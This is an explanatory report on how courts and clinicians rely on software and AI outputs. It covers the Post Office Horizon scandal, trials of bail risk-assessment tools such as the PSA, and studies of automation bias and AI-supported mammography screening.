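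Investigators still had a duty to check. Duncan Atkinson KC analysed 22 of the prosecutions in an expert report for the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2023) and found repeated failures to follow lines of inquiry that might have pointed away from the suspect. For instance, an investigator could have asked whether there was any sign that an operator accused of stealing £74,000 had the money.

### How the convictions were overturned

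About 555 operators, led by Alan Bates, sued the Post Office together. They could afford things Misra could not, including experts with access to thousands of Fujitsu's fault records. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting them, according to Computer Weekly.

In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original Horizon was not remotely robust, and that faults in it and in early versions of Horizon Online had caused false shortfalls. He compared the Post Office's denials to claiming that the earth is flat. He also found that Fujitsu staff could use remote access to change branch accounts without the operator's knowledge.

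The criminal convictions still stood, because a civil judgment doesn't overturn them. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of the 42 convictions it reviewed, including Misra's and Hamilton's. Guildhall Chambers explains that the court quashed them because a fair trial had been impossible and because prosecuting these people at all was an affront to the public conscience. The other three appeals failed because the court found that Horizon data had not been essential to those prosecutions.

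Hearing hundreds of appeals individually would have taken years, and many people were unwilling to return to court. Parliament therefore passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act in May 2024, which quashed convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met set conditions, without an appeal. Scotland passed its own law. The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) reports that the Act had quashed 611 convictions, but that 174 people had not answered official letters asking about their convictions.

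Critics objected that Parliament was overruling the courts, and that the Act would clear some people who really had stolen. The government accepted that some guilty people would be cleared, which was reasonable because the Post Office's conduct had made it very hard to tell the guilty from the innocent, and the innocent had already waited up to two decades.

Compensation has been slower. The three main schemes had paid about £1.44 billion by 31 January 2026, and Fujitsu had contributed nothing, although it acknowledges a moral obligation to do so. The inquiry has published only the first of its report's six volumes, which covers the human impact and compensation. In July, Williams (2026) said in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the other five would appear together and were "still some months away". They will cover who knew what and are due early in 2027, according to a BBC report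 relayed by UA.News in *UK police focus on 15 suspects in Horizon case*.

Police were focusing on 15 suspects in late November 2026 and had interviewed 12 of them under caution, but prosecutors had not yet decided whether to charge anyone (Rowe, *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*). Capture, an accounting system that some branches used before Horizon, was probably faulty too, so there may be wrongful convictions from before Horizon.

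### Changing the presumption

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change the presumption that computers work correctly. It suggested that new rules should cover records generated by software, such as Horizon's accounts or the results of automated fraud detection. The rules would not cover breathalyser readings or material that a device merely captures, such as text messages and photographs.

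This distinction is a sensible way to keep ordinary messages out of a technical dispute, but breathalysers fit it badly because they calculate a result, just as accounting software does. A better reason to treat breathalysers differently is that the authorities test and approve each model before the police use it. The amount of proof a court demands could depend on how well somebody independent has tested the system and how much of the case rests on its output.

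PROBabLE Futures (2025), a university research project on AI in criminal justice, told the ministry that both section 69 and the presumption are out of date because the justice system now uses software whose outputs are probabilities. Asking whether such software was "operating properly" may reveal very little. For example, the face search that led police to Robert Dillon could have been operating as its designers intended.

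In 2020 the barrister Paul Marshall and a group of computer scientists and lawyers proposed a two-stage rule for computer evidence. The side relying on a system would first disclose its known faults, its security record and how the operator managed changes to it. That side would have to prove the system was reliable only if the disclosure raised real doubts. Disclosure would take little work for a well-run system, whose owner should have the records anyway, and it would have given McLachlan much of what he asked for in 2010. But the rule would depend on honest disclosure, which the Post Office's existing duties had failed to secure, so a court would need some way to check that the list of faults was complete.

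American rule-makers have been considering their own rule on machine-generated evidence. In England and Wales, the presumption remains in force. The call for evidence closed in April 2025, and in September 2026 the ministry was still promising on its web page to publish a summary of the responses "in due course".

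## Risk scores in bail hearings

English courts presumed that Horizon worked unless someone could show otherwise. In the United States, critics have feared that judges would trust risk scores as readily. These scores predict whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime.

Two 2016 disputes over COMPAS, a commercial tool with a secret formula, made this fear widely known. ProPublica reported that among defendants in one Florida county who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black defendants as higher-risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The company replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both claims can be true, because when one group has a higher rearrest rate, an imperfect score that means the same thing for both groups will generally have different error rates for each.

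In *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin judge mentioned a COMPAS risk score when sentencing Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Loomis objected that he could not challenge a secret formula. The state's supreme court upheld the sentence but ruled that a score must not decide a sentence by itself, and it required written warnings about the tool's limits.

It was unclear at first how far judges deferred to risk scores. Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* that most of the debate was about whether the scores were accurate and fair, not how they changed judges' decisions. Researchers have since measured that effect, mainly in bail decisions.

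### Nine facts and a local formula

Soon after an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial. The judge may accept a promise to return, demand cash bail or, in some places, order detention. Dozens of American jurisdictions give judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) to help them decide. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropic foundation, funded its development. Scientists built it from past data on criminal records, missed court dates and new crimes, according to A2J Lab's *Dane County PSA DMF RCT Interim Report*.

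The PSA has nine inputs: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, any earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, missed court dates in the past two years, older missed court dates, and any earlier sentence to jail or prison. Race and gender are not inputs.

The PSA scores risk by adding points. For the risk of missing court, a pending charge, a past conviction and a missed court date more than two years ago add 1 point each. One missed date in the past two years adds 2, and two or more add 4. A conversion table turns the total, from 0 to 7, into a score from 1 to 6. A second score, also from 1 to 6, covers the risk of new crimes, and a yes-or-no flag covers new violent crimes. Utah Judiciary's *Public Safety Assessment* page has a guide to calculating the scores by hand, so Loomis's objection to secrecy does not apply to the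 PSA.

A local formula, the decision-making framework, then combines the scores with local law, resources and tolerance of risk to produce a recommendation. Utah has a separate framework for each county, so two people with identical scores can get different recommendations. A judge can accept the prediction and reasonably reject the recommendation, because the recommendation also depends on someone's view of how much risk is acceptable.

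### Outcomes that nobody observes

Researchers cannot observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because judges' decisions determine which outcomes researchers can see. A similar gap exists when a defendant pays cash bail, since nobody learns how he would have behaved if released without it.

Researchers can avoid part of the problem by showing judges the score in a random half of cases. Suppose there are 1,000 defendants in each half, and judges release 750 in each half without bail. Of those released, 150 are rearrested in the half without scores and 130 in the half with them. The scores have reduced the number of releases that end in a rearrest by 20.

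The other kind of mistake, a false positive, is to demand bail from someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it. Let *N* be the number of defendants in each half who would have stayed out of trouble if released. *N* is unknown, but random assignment makes it about the same in both halves. There are *N* − 600 false positives without the scores and *N* − 620 with them, so the scores have prevented 20 of these as well, whatever *N* is.

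The trial would show that the scores prevented 40 mistakes per 1,000 defendants, but not whether the total fell from 170 to 130 or from 400 to 360.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) developed this method and extended it to a tool that decides alone. Evaluating the tool alone is harder because no group of defendants had their bail set by it. Researchers can see how defendants behaved when the judge released them and the tool would have demanded bail, but when the judge demanded bail and the tool would have released them, researchers can't see how they would have behaved without it. They can therefore only calculate a best and a worst case for the tool, which are close together when the judge and the tool mostly agree.

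### The trial in Dane County, Wisconsin

The first randomised trial of the PSA ran in Dane County from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Clerks gave the court a printout of the scores and the recommendation if the case number ended in an even digit. Court commissioners set bail there, though the published papers call them judges.

Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, and describe the results as an illustration of their method, not the final analysis. Judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when they did not see it and 75.5% when they did.

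Judges' decisions matched the tool's recommendations more often when they saw its printout. When it recommended cash bail, the share of defendants who had to pay rose from 43% to 52%. When it recommended release on a signed promise, the share who got it rose from 85% to 89%. The two shifts cancelled out, so judges demanded bail from about 25% of defendants with or without the printout, and the total alone would suggest that they ignored it.

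The scores did not make the judges' decisions measurably more accurate. The differences in both kinds of mistake were close to zero and not statistically significant. The judges also did not get noticeably better at telling which recommendations to reject.

The tool alone would have demanded bail from 36% of defendants, including far more who didn't need it. Whether this makes it worse than the judges overall depends on how one weighs the two kinds of mistake. For new crimes of any kind, the data clearly favour the judges only if a needless demand for bail counts as at least 1.78 times as bad as a release that ends in a rearrest. In an earlier version of the paper, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), this threshold is 1.63 for missed court dates and 0.35 for violent crimes. Below these values the comparison is inconclusive, and no weighting between 1 to 100 and 100 to 1 clearly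 favoured the tool.

The researchers also gave the defendants' details to Llama 3, an older open-weight language model, which was harsher than the judges too. Newer models might do better, but they would still have only a dozen facts about each person, while the judges also had a police affidavit and often heard from lawyers on both sides.

Danser, Greiner and colleagues (2024) summarise the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. The largest change they describe was for defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for risk of a new crime. Judges released 45% of them without bail when they saw the scores and 58% when they did not. Most of the difference came from bail set at $500 or less. The share of all defendants accused of a new crime was 28% with the scores and 27% without, a difference well within what chance could produce. Missed court dates, days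 in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

Danser and colleagues suggest two explanations. One is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only a little more often than people with low ones. The tool may work better elsewhere. PRA's *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025), a test in South Dakota, found that the tool predicted missed court dates poorly but new arrests fairly well.

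The other explanation is that bail rarely changes what people do. Danser and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released on a promise but not if they had to post bail. If so, changing the decision for 13 of every 100 high-scoring defendants would change the behaviour of fewer than one of those 100, an effect too small for a trial of this size to detect.

The paper concludes that the tool did no harm, which is fair for the averages measured. But some people had to find several hundred dollars because a judge relied on a score that predicted little.

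The trial could have missed some of the tool's influence because the same judges heard cases with and without its printouts. A judge who learned from the printouts might have applied the lesson to the other cases, which would have made decisions in the two groups more alike. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane data to simulate how biases in judges' behaviour could shift the measured effect of a score.

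### Stricter judges in Utah

A second trial covered 9,855 first-arrest cases in four Utah counties. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Utah judge makes the first bail decision online from a file, with no hearing and no lawyers. The file contains the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, whatever criminal record the judge looks up and, for a random half of defendants, the PSA.

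The judges were much harsher than the tool's recommendations. According to the paper, they imposed cash bail "even when the PSA recommended" release in 52.7% of cases without the PSA and 46.1% of cases with it. The case counts show that these are percentages of all cases in each group. The tool recommended release for about two-thirds of defendants, and judges demanded cash bail from about 80% of those defendants without the PSA and 72% with it.

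The same correction applies to releases against the tool's advice. The paper puts them at about 5%, but they made up roughly 15% of the cases in which the tool had advised against release.

| | Dane, without PSA | Dane, with PSA | Utah, without PSA | Utah, with PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool advised against release without bail | 36% | 35% | 34% | 36% |
| Judge refused release without bail | 25% | 26% | 82% | 76% |
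| Judge and tool agreed | 70% | 76% | 42% | 48% |

The tool was about equally strict in both places, but the Utah judges demanded bail about three times as often as those in Dane County. The defendants may have differed, and a Utah judge who has seen only the arresting officer's account may feel safer demanding bail that can be lowered at a later hearing. Seeing the PSA raised agreement by about six percentage points in both trials. But in Utah most of the change was towards leniency, and the share of defendants released without bail rose from about 18% to 24%.

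The rearrest figures do not show whether the harsher judges were wrong. In cases decided without the PSA, police rearrested 9.8% of defendants when the judge agreed with the tool's recommendation to release them, and 14.0% when the judge required bail against the tool's recommendation. The judges may have spotted real risks that the tool missed. But jail itself can also affect rearrests. People can't commit new crimes outside while they are locked up, but they can lose their jobs and become more likely to be arrested later.

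Imai and colleagues argue that judges need to know whether bail would make a difference, which even an accurate risk score doesn't show. Some defendants would stay out of trouble with or without bail, and some would reoffend either way. Bail would prevent others from reoffending, but it would cause a few to reoffend, perhaps because jail disrupted their lives. A judge can't tell from a high score whether bail would stop a defendant from reoffending, and has good reason to demand it only if it would. Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores" that would account for what would happen under each possible decision, but they have not built one for courts to use.

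### New York's release recommendations

New York City's own tool, the Release Assessment, predicts only whether people will return to court. *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment* (Goh, Rempel and Weill, 2025) compared the tool's recommendations with judges' decisions in 251,917 arraignments from 2021 to 2023. The tool recommended release without conditions for 88% of people, far more than judges released.

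| Charge | Tool recommended release | Judges released | Judges released, when the tool recommended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent felony | 79% | 25% | 30% |
| Nonviolent felony | 77% | 42% | 51% |
| Misdemeanour | 92% | 78% | 83% |

These rates measure how often judges agreed with the tool, not how much they relied on it. The 83% rate for misdemeanours might have been similar without the tool, because judges released 78% of all people charged with misdemeanours. For violent felonies, the published percentages imply that judges released 30% of people when the tool recommended release and about 6% when it didn't. Even this gap could arise if no judge read the recommendations, because judges and the tool consider much of the same information. Goh and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether judges considered the recommendations.

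They nevertheless think that judges should follow the tool more often. State law requires judges to base these decisions on what is needed to ensure that people return to court. Among people who were recommended for release and were free before trial, 90% attended every court date. Judges were less likely to follow such a recommendation when someone had prior convictions or no stable address, although the tool had already accounted for both.

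This is a strong argument for misdemeanours, because judges released most of the defendants and their attendance is known. It is weaker for violent felonies, where judges set bail or ordered detention in 41% of the cases that the tool recommended for release. The 90% figure excludes everyone who stayed in jail, and judges may have jailed the people least likely to return. The law is also less clear than the tool, because it lists many factors that judges must consider, including, since 2022, whether the alleged crime caused serious harm.

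Differences between judges are harder to defend. Judges in the Bronx followed 72% of release recommendations for nonviolent felonies, while those in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island followed between 39% and 43%. In violent felony cases where the tool recommended release, judges released 43% of white people, 32% of Hispanic people and 26% of Black people. When Goh and colleagues accounted for charges, records and other factors, the gap between white and Black people shrank from 17 percentage points to 9. The tool had recommended release for nearly equal shares of each group, so the disparity came from how judges departed from it.

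### Judges who overruled the tool

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) tested whether judges make better decisions than a risk assessment tool when they overrule it. They studied 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city that had built its own tool. The judges overruled 18% of the tool's recommendations, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

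A judge might overrule the tool because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, which isn't a mistake. To account for this, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the tool had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. If she chose better than the tool, the people she released would miss fewer court dates and have fewer new arrests than those the tool would have released.

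The selective labels problem also applies here, because judges had detained some of the people whom the tool would have released. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random within each shift. Some judges released almost everyone with a low score, and their cases show how low-scoring defendants behave as a group. Angelova and colleagues plotted misconduct against release rates for all the judges, then extended the line to estimate what would happen if a judge released everyone below a given score.

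About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, their overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or got arrested by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing at random which recommendations to overrule. Following the tool would have given better results, so this is underreliance.

The other 10% of judges beat the tool. They overruled it about as often as their colleagues did, and for people with similar records, so the difference probably came from how they used facts that the tool lacked. In a survey, they said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing that another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while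 on release. The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but had about as many years of experience.

The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to show reliably which ones are good. This makes it hard to let those judges overrule the tool while discouraging the rest from doing so.

Angelova and colleagues assume that judges care only about the misconduct counted in the study. A judge who would accept several missed court dates to prevent one violent crime might look unskilled when she just had different priorities. The researchers repeated the analysis counting only missed dates, only new crimes and only new violent crimes, and the results were similar, so different priorities are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

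### How a tool can win one comparison and lose another

In the mid-Atlantic city the tool beat most judges, but in Dane County the PSA did no better than the judges and probably did worse. One likely reason is that the city's tool was better. The city had developed it on local defendants and updated it several times, and its predictions were nearly as good as those of a more sophisticated machine-learning model. The PSA uses the same formula everywhere, and in Dane County its scores barely separated people who would miss court from those who wouldn't.

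The judges also had different information. In Dane County, a defence lawyer could tell the judge about the defendant's job and family. The judges in the mid-Atlantic city generally decided from a written report before a hearing that lasted less than five minutes, so most of them had less to add.

The same tool and judge could produce both results, because the studies made different comparisons. Suppose police would rearrest 25 of 100 defendants if the court released them all. A judge demands bail from 25 people, 10 of whom would be rearrested. She has made 15 needless demands and missed 15 people who would be rearrested, a total of 30 mistakes. The tool ranks people slightly better, and its 25 highest scorers include 12 who would be rearrested. Demanding bail from those 25 instead would produce 13 mistakes of each kind, or 26 in all. The tool therefore makes fewer mistakes at equal release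 rates, which is the comparison Angelova and colleagues made.

But suppose the local formula recommends bail for the 36 highest scorers, who include 15 of the people who would be rearrested. The tool then recommends bail needlessly for 21 people and misses 10 who would be rearrested. That is 31 mistakes in total, so it does worse in the comparison. Ben-Michael and colleagues made this second comparison, using the recommendation that the judges actually received. A county in this position should keep the scores and change the formula.

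Whether the judge or the tool does better also depends on how much each kind of mistake matters. If missing someone who would be rearrested is twice as bad as demanding bail needlessly, the judge's mistakes add up to 45 and those of the 36-person recommendation to 41, so the tool does better again. A judge and a county official who agree on every number here could still disagree about whether to follow the recommendation, because they may weigh the two mistakes differently.

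### Recommendations as cover

A recommendation can change a judge's decision even if she learns nothing from the score. The economist Alex Albright studied this in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023) compares cases with and without a lenient recommendation to separate its effect from that of the risk information. The recommendation made judges considerably more likely to be lenient in borderline cases.

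Albright's explanation is that the recommendation protected judges from blame. A judge who releases a defendant on her own initiative may face a public outcry if the defendant commits a violent crime, but a judge who followed an official recommendation can point to it. But in an earlier paper, Albright found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override the lenient default for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

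*Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2024), an interview study by the sociologist Sino Esthappan, found that judges used risk scores selectively. They relied on scores to get through routine cases quickly or to justify decisions that might attract criticism, but discounted scores that conflicted with their own view of a serious charge. A judge who cites a high score when jailing someone may therefore have made the decision before looking at the score. Similarly, the mention of COMPAS at Loomis's sentencing did not by itself show that the score had lengthened his sentence.

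A judge who cites high risk scores and ignores low ones makes her decisions look more objective without making them more accurate. An appeal court could look for this selective use by comparing the cases in which she mentioned the score with those in which she had a score but didn't mention it.

### How far judges deferred

The two randomised trials give the best estimate of how much judges defer to the tool. In Dane County, the judge and the tool disagreed in 30.1% of cases without the printout and 24.5% with it, so the printout reduced disagreements by about a fifth. In Utah it reduced them by about a tenth. Volunteers in the face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues switched to the algorithm's answer about half the time when they disagreed with it. The court figures are net changes, so they would understate the tool's influence if it also led some judges away from its recommendation.

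In the mid-Atlantic city, release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention. Part of that drop could be a response to the higher score itself. Judges there still released more than half of the people whom the tool recommended detaining.

The fear that judges would simply follow the scores was therefore mostly wrong about bail. In Dane County, some judges relied too much on weak predictions, but only in a small share of cases. In the mid-Atlantic city, the more serious mistake was overruling a better tool. Arnold Ventures helped fund the PSA and the Dane and Utah research, but a sponsor would not have wanted the disappointing results from Dane County.

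None of these studies tested COMPAS or sentencing, the subject of *Loomis*. Overreliance is harder to measure in sentencing because a judge may also consider punishment and other aims that a risk score does not account for. A judge who gives a low-risk offender a long sentence for a terrible crime may still have judged the risk correctly.

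## AI readings of mammograms

Researchers can test deference to AI more fully in breast cancer screening than in bail decisions, because they eventually learn most of the outcomes. A biopsy can show whether a suspicious area was cancer, and a cancer that radiologists miss often causes symptoms within a few years. Researchers can therefore measure how well screening works with AI and how often radiologists follow its mistakes.

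### How AI enters screening

A mammogram is an X-ray of the breast. In European programmes, two radiologists usually read each woman's mammogram and recall her for more tests if they find something suspicious. Only about 6 women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so nearly all the mammograms radiologists read are of healthy breasts.

In MASAI, a randomised trial in southwest Sweden, AI software scored each scan for risk, determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). The software, Transpara, scored scans from 1 to 10 and was meant to give each score to about a tenth of them. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also flagged roughly the top 1% as extra-high risk, and radiologists had instructions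 to recall the women in this group unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

Radiologists could see the score from the start, but the marks showing where to look stayed hidden until they switched them on at the end of the reading, so they had to search the image themselves first. Hernström and colleagues wanted the score to make radiologists less inclined to recall women with low scores and less likely to overlook cancer in women with high ones. This is a sensible use of base rates if the scores are accurate.

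### Radiologists who followed wrong advice

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
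|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Wrong suggestions greatly reduced accuracy at every level of experience. The inexperienced radiologists were the most likely to follow a suggestion that made a scan look more suspicious than it was. The tool's suggestions were right for 70% of the 40 scans, and the two less experienced groups did worse than the tool alone, as volunteers did in the face-matching experiments.

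These figures don't show how many cancers the radiologists would miss at work, because a rating can be wrong by one step without changing what happens to the patient. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the AI system was simulated. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust it, and 30% of the later ones were wrong.

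Experience may offer more protection in other tasks. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a test in which nine doctors read brain scans with and without an AI that raised false alarms on them. Inexperienced doctors judged the scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced doctors did so in 19 of 30 readings both times.

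In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) compared mammogram readings made with and without a real AI product. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS), with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone and again with the AI six weeks later. The cases included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. The median reader found 71% of these alone and 39% with the AI.

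On 14 scans of healthy women that the AI had wrongly marked, the readers cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. If they had simply deferred to the AI, they would have cleared fewer with it. A likely reason for the improvement is that the software displayed marks with scores as low as 10 out of 100, and a low score may have reassured the readers. In an example from AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the highest score on a healthy woman's scan was 35. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked something on it without AI, and two did so with AI.

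Eye tracking showed that, on the cancers the AI had missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second with AI and 0.47 without. This 6% drop seems too small to explain why readers found barely half as many of these cancers with AI, although the radiologist Pesapane (2026), in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, explains the missed cancers by the eye-tracking results. Readers may have seen many of the cancers and dismissed them because the software had not marked them. That would fit Howard and colleagues' finding that a label changes how much evidence people demand without changing how well they can tell faces apart.

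### Anchoring in pathology

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts, most of whom had more than 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, which helps show whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic tests. Two weeks later they repeated the task with a working AI program, which was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

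The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. Of the 560 estimates made with AI, 38 (about 7%) replaced a correct answer with a wrong one that agreed with the AI, and 29 corrected a mistake. On this measure, the advice did slightly more harm than good. But the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points with no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with ten seconds per image.

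The 7% is a share of all 560 estimates, including those where the AI was right, so the experts must have given up correct answers more than 7% of the time when the AI was wrong. But some of the 38 changes might have happened without the AI's advice, because a person who estimates the same image twice can give one answer above 25% and one below.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has seen. In their model of the final estimates, the expert's own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had 0.44. The AI's weight was 0.48 with a time limit and 0.41 without one. Wrong advice overturned a correct answer 19 times in each condition, but the resulting answers were off by an average of 27.8 points with the time limit and 19.4 without it.

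A weight of 0.44 is not excessive if the expert and the AI are about equally accurate, since the best weight would then be 0.5. The 0.44 may also overstate the AI's influence, because the AI's figure and the expert's second estimate both depend on the true percentage. The AI's figure would therefore help predict the second estimate even if the expert had never seen that figure.

### More cancers found in the Swedish trial

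The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the usual reading by two radiologists. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) later reported the trial's interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening.

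| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Screening with AI found 29% more cancers than screening without it, with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false positives. The radiologists did not follow the software blindly. They recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women it had flagged as extra-high risk, although they had been instructed to recall nearly all of them. Recalling the other 400 would have increased total recalls by more than a third.

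The 12% drop in interval cancers could easily be due to chance, since the margin of error runs from a 35% drop to an 18% rise. The researchers set out to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and they did.

Radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening with AI than without, but the published rates correspond to only 11 fewer interval cancers (82 versus 93). Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so most of the extra ones found at screening probably would not have come to light within two years. Some would have caused trouble later, and finding those early may save lives. Others might never have harmed the woman, which doctors call overdiagnosis, and treating them does her no good.

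Hernström and colleagues argue that most of the extra cancers were worth finding. Of the 76, 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and none of the increase in in situ cancers was in the lowest grade. That is reassuring, but 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The next round of screening should help to settle the matter, because if AI mostly found dangerous cancers early, radiologists should then find fewer in the AI group.

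### How German radiologists used the alerts

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk et al., 2025) reports on the German PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Two radiologists read every scan, and each chose whether to use the AI for it. Vara's software tagged the least suspicious scans as "normal". Its "safety net" alert appeared only after a radiologist had cleared a scan that the software rated highly suspicious.

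In PRAIM, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, and recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it. These figures are adjusted for differences in who read the scans and what the AI predicted. Before adjustment, the cancer rates were closer (6.4 with AI and 6.0 without), and radiologists recalled more women with AI (44.5 per 1,000, against 38.4 without). The adjustment was reasonable because radiologists had used the AI more often on scans it tagged as normal. But MASAI is stronger evidence because its random assignment made this adjustment unnecessary. Some of the PRAIM researchers also work for Vara.

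Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the safety net's 2,233 alerts. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, so 38% of the women recalled after these alerts had cancer, compared with about 15% of all women recalled in the AI group. Some of the rejected alerts may also have been right, but the study lacked the data on interval cancers that could show this.

The "normal" tags allow a rough check for automation bias in real work, because the software also scored the scans that radiologists read without it. When neither radiologist could see the tag, they found 25 cancers in 107,164 tagged scans, or 2.3 per 10,000. When at least one could see it, they found 20 in 154,891, or 1.3 per 10,000. At the higher rate, they would have found about 36 in the second group, so the tags may have led them to miss about 16 cancers. The numbers are small and the scans were not randomly assigned,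 so the gap could have another cause, but the proportional drop is about the same as the one Taib and colleagues measured. The 204 diagnoses after alerts far outnumber those 16, although the other radiologist would have caught some of the 204 anyway.

### Why both sets of findings can be true

Radiologists can follow wrong AI advice too often and still find more cancers with AI than without it, if the advice is right often enough. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 women with cancer, the AI marks the cancer in 800, and its marks raise the share of those cancers that radiologists find from 75% to 85%. For the 200 cancers that the AI misses, the share falls from 71% to 39%, as in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. Radiologists would then find 758 of the 1,000 cancers with AI, compared with 742 without it.

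| | Cancers | Found without AI | Found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI marks the cancer | 800 | 600 | 680 |
| AI misses the cancer | 200 | 142 | 78 |
| Total | 1,000 | 742 | 758 |

Because of the AI, radiologists miss 64 cancers that they would have found alone, but find 80 others that they would have missed. If they responded to the AI in the same way but it missed 35% of the cancers, as it did in the test set that Taib and colleagues used, they would find 65 extra cancers and miss 112 that they would have found alone. On these assumptions, the AI increases the number of cancers found only if it marks more than about 76% of them.

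The 64 cancers are still a real loss, and a better workflow could catch some of them. In MASAI, radiologists searched every scan before they saw the AI's marks, and a second radiologist read only the scans with the highest scores. In PRAIM, a radiologist had to give her own answer before an alert could appear, and two radiologists still read each scan.

The potential gain is large because radiologists working without AI miss many cancers too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave its top score to 87.1% of cancers found at screening. It gave the same score to 45.0% of interval cancers, on mammograms that radiologists had cleared. But radiologists can't recall every woman with a top score, because most of them don't have cancer.

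### How far the results carry over

The benefit varies between products and programmes. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* (Sossavi, Roy and Molière, 2026) combined 13 studies covering 1.03 million screenings and found that, on average, AI changed neither the number of cancers found nor the number of recalls. Some of those studies applied AI to old scans. Nobody had called back the women whom only the AI flagged, so the selective labels problem can hide part of AI's benefit in these studies.

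*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026), a report on the GEMINI study in Scotland, points out that the gains from AI depend on the tool and how a programme uses it. For example, it cites a Swedish study in which one radiologist with AI found only 4% more cancers than two radiologists.

The same product can perform differently after an update or on new scans. A later version of Transpara gave its top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. Google's system did well on old NHS scans, but when researchers ran it live at 12 sites, the new scans differed enough that the researchers had to reset its threshold (*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*).

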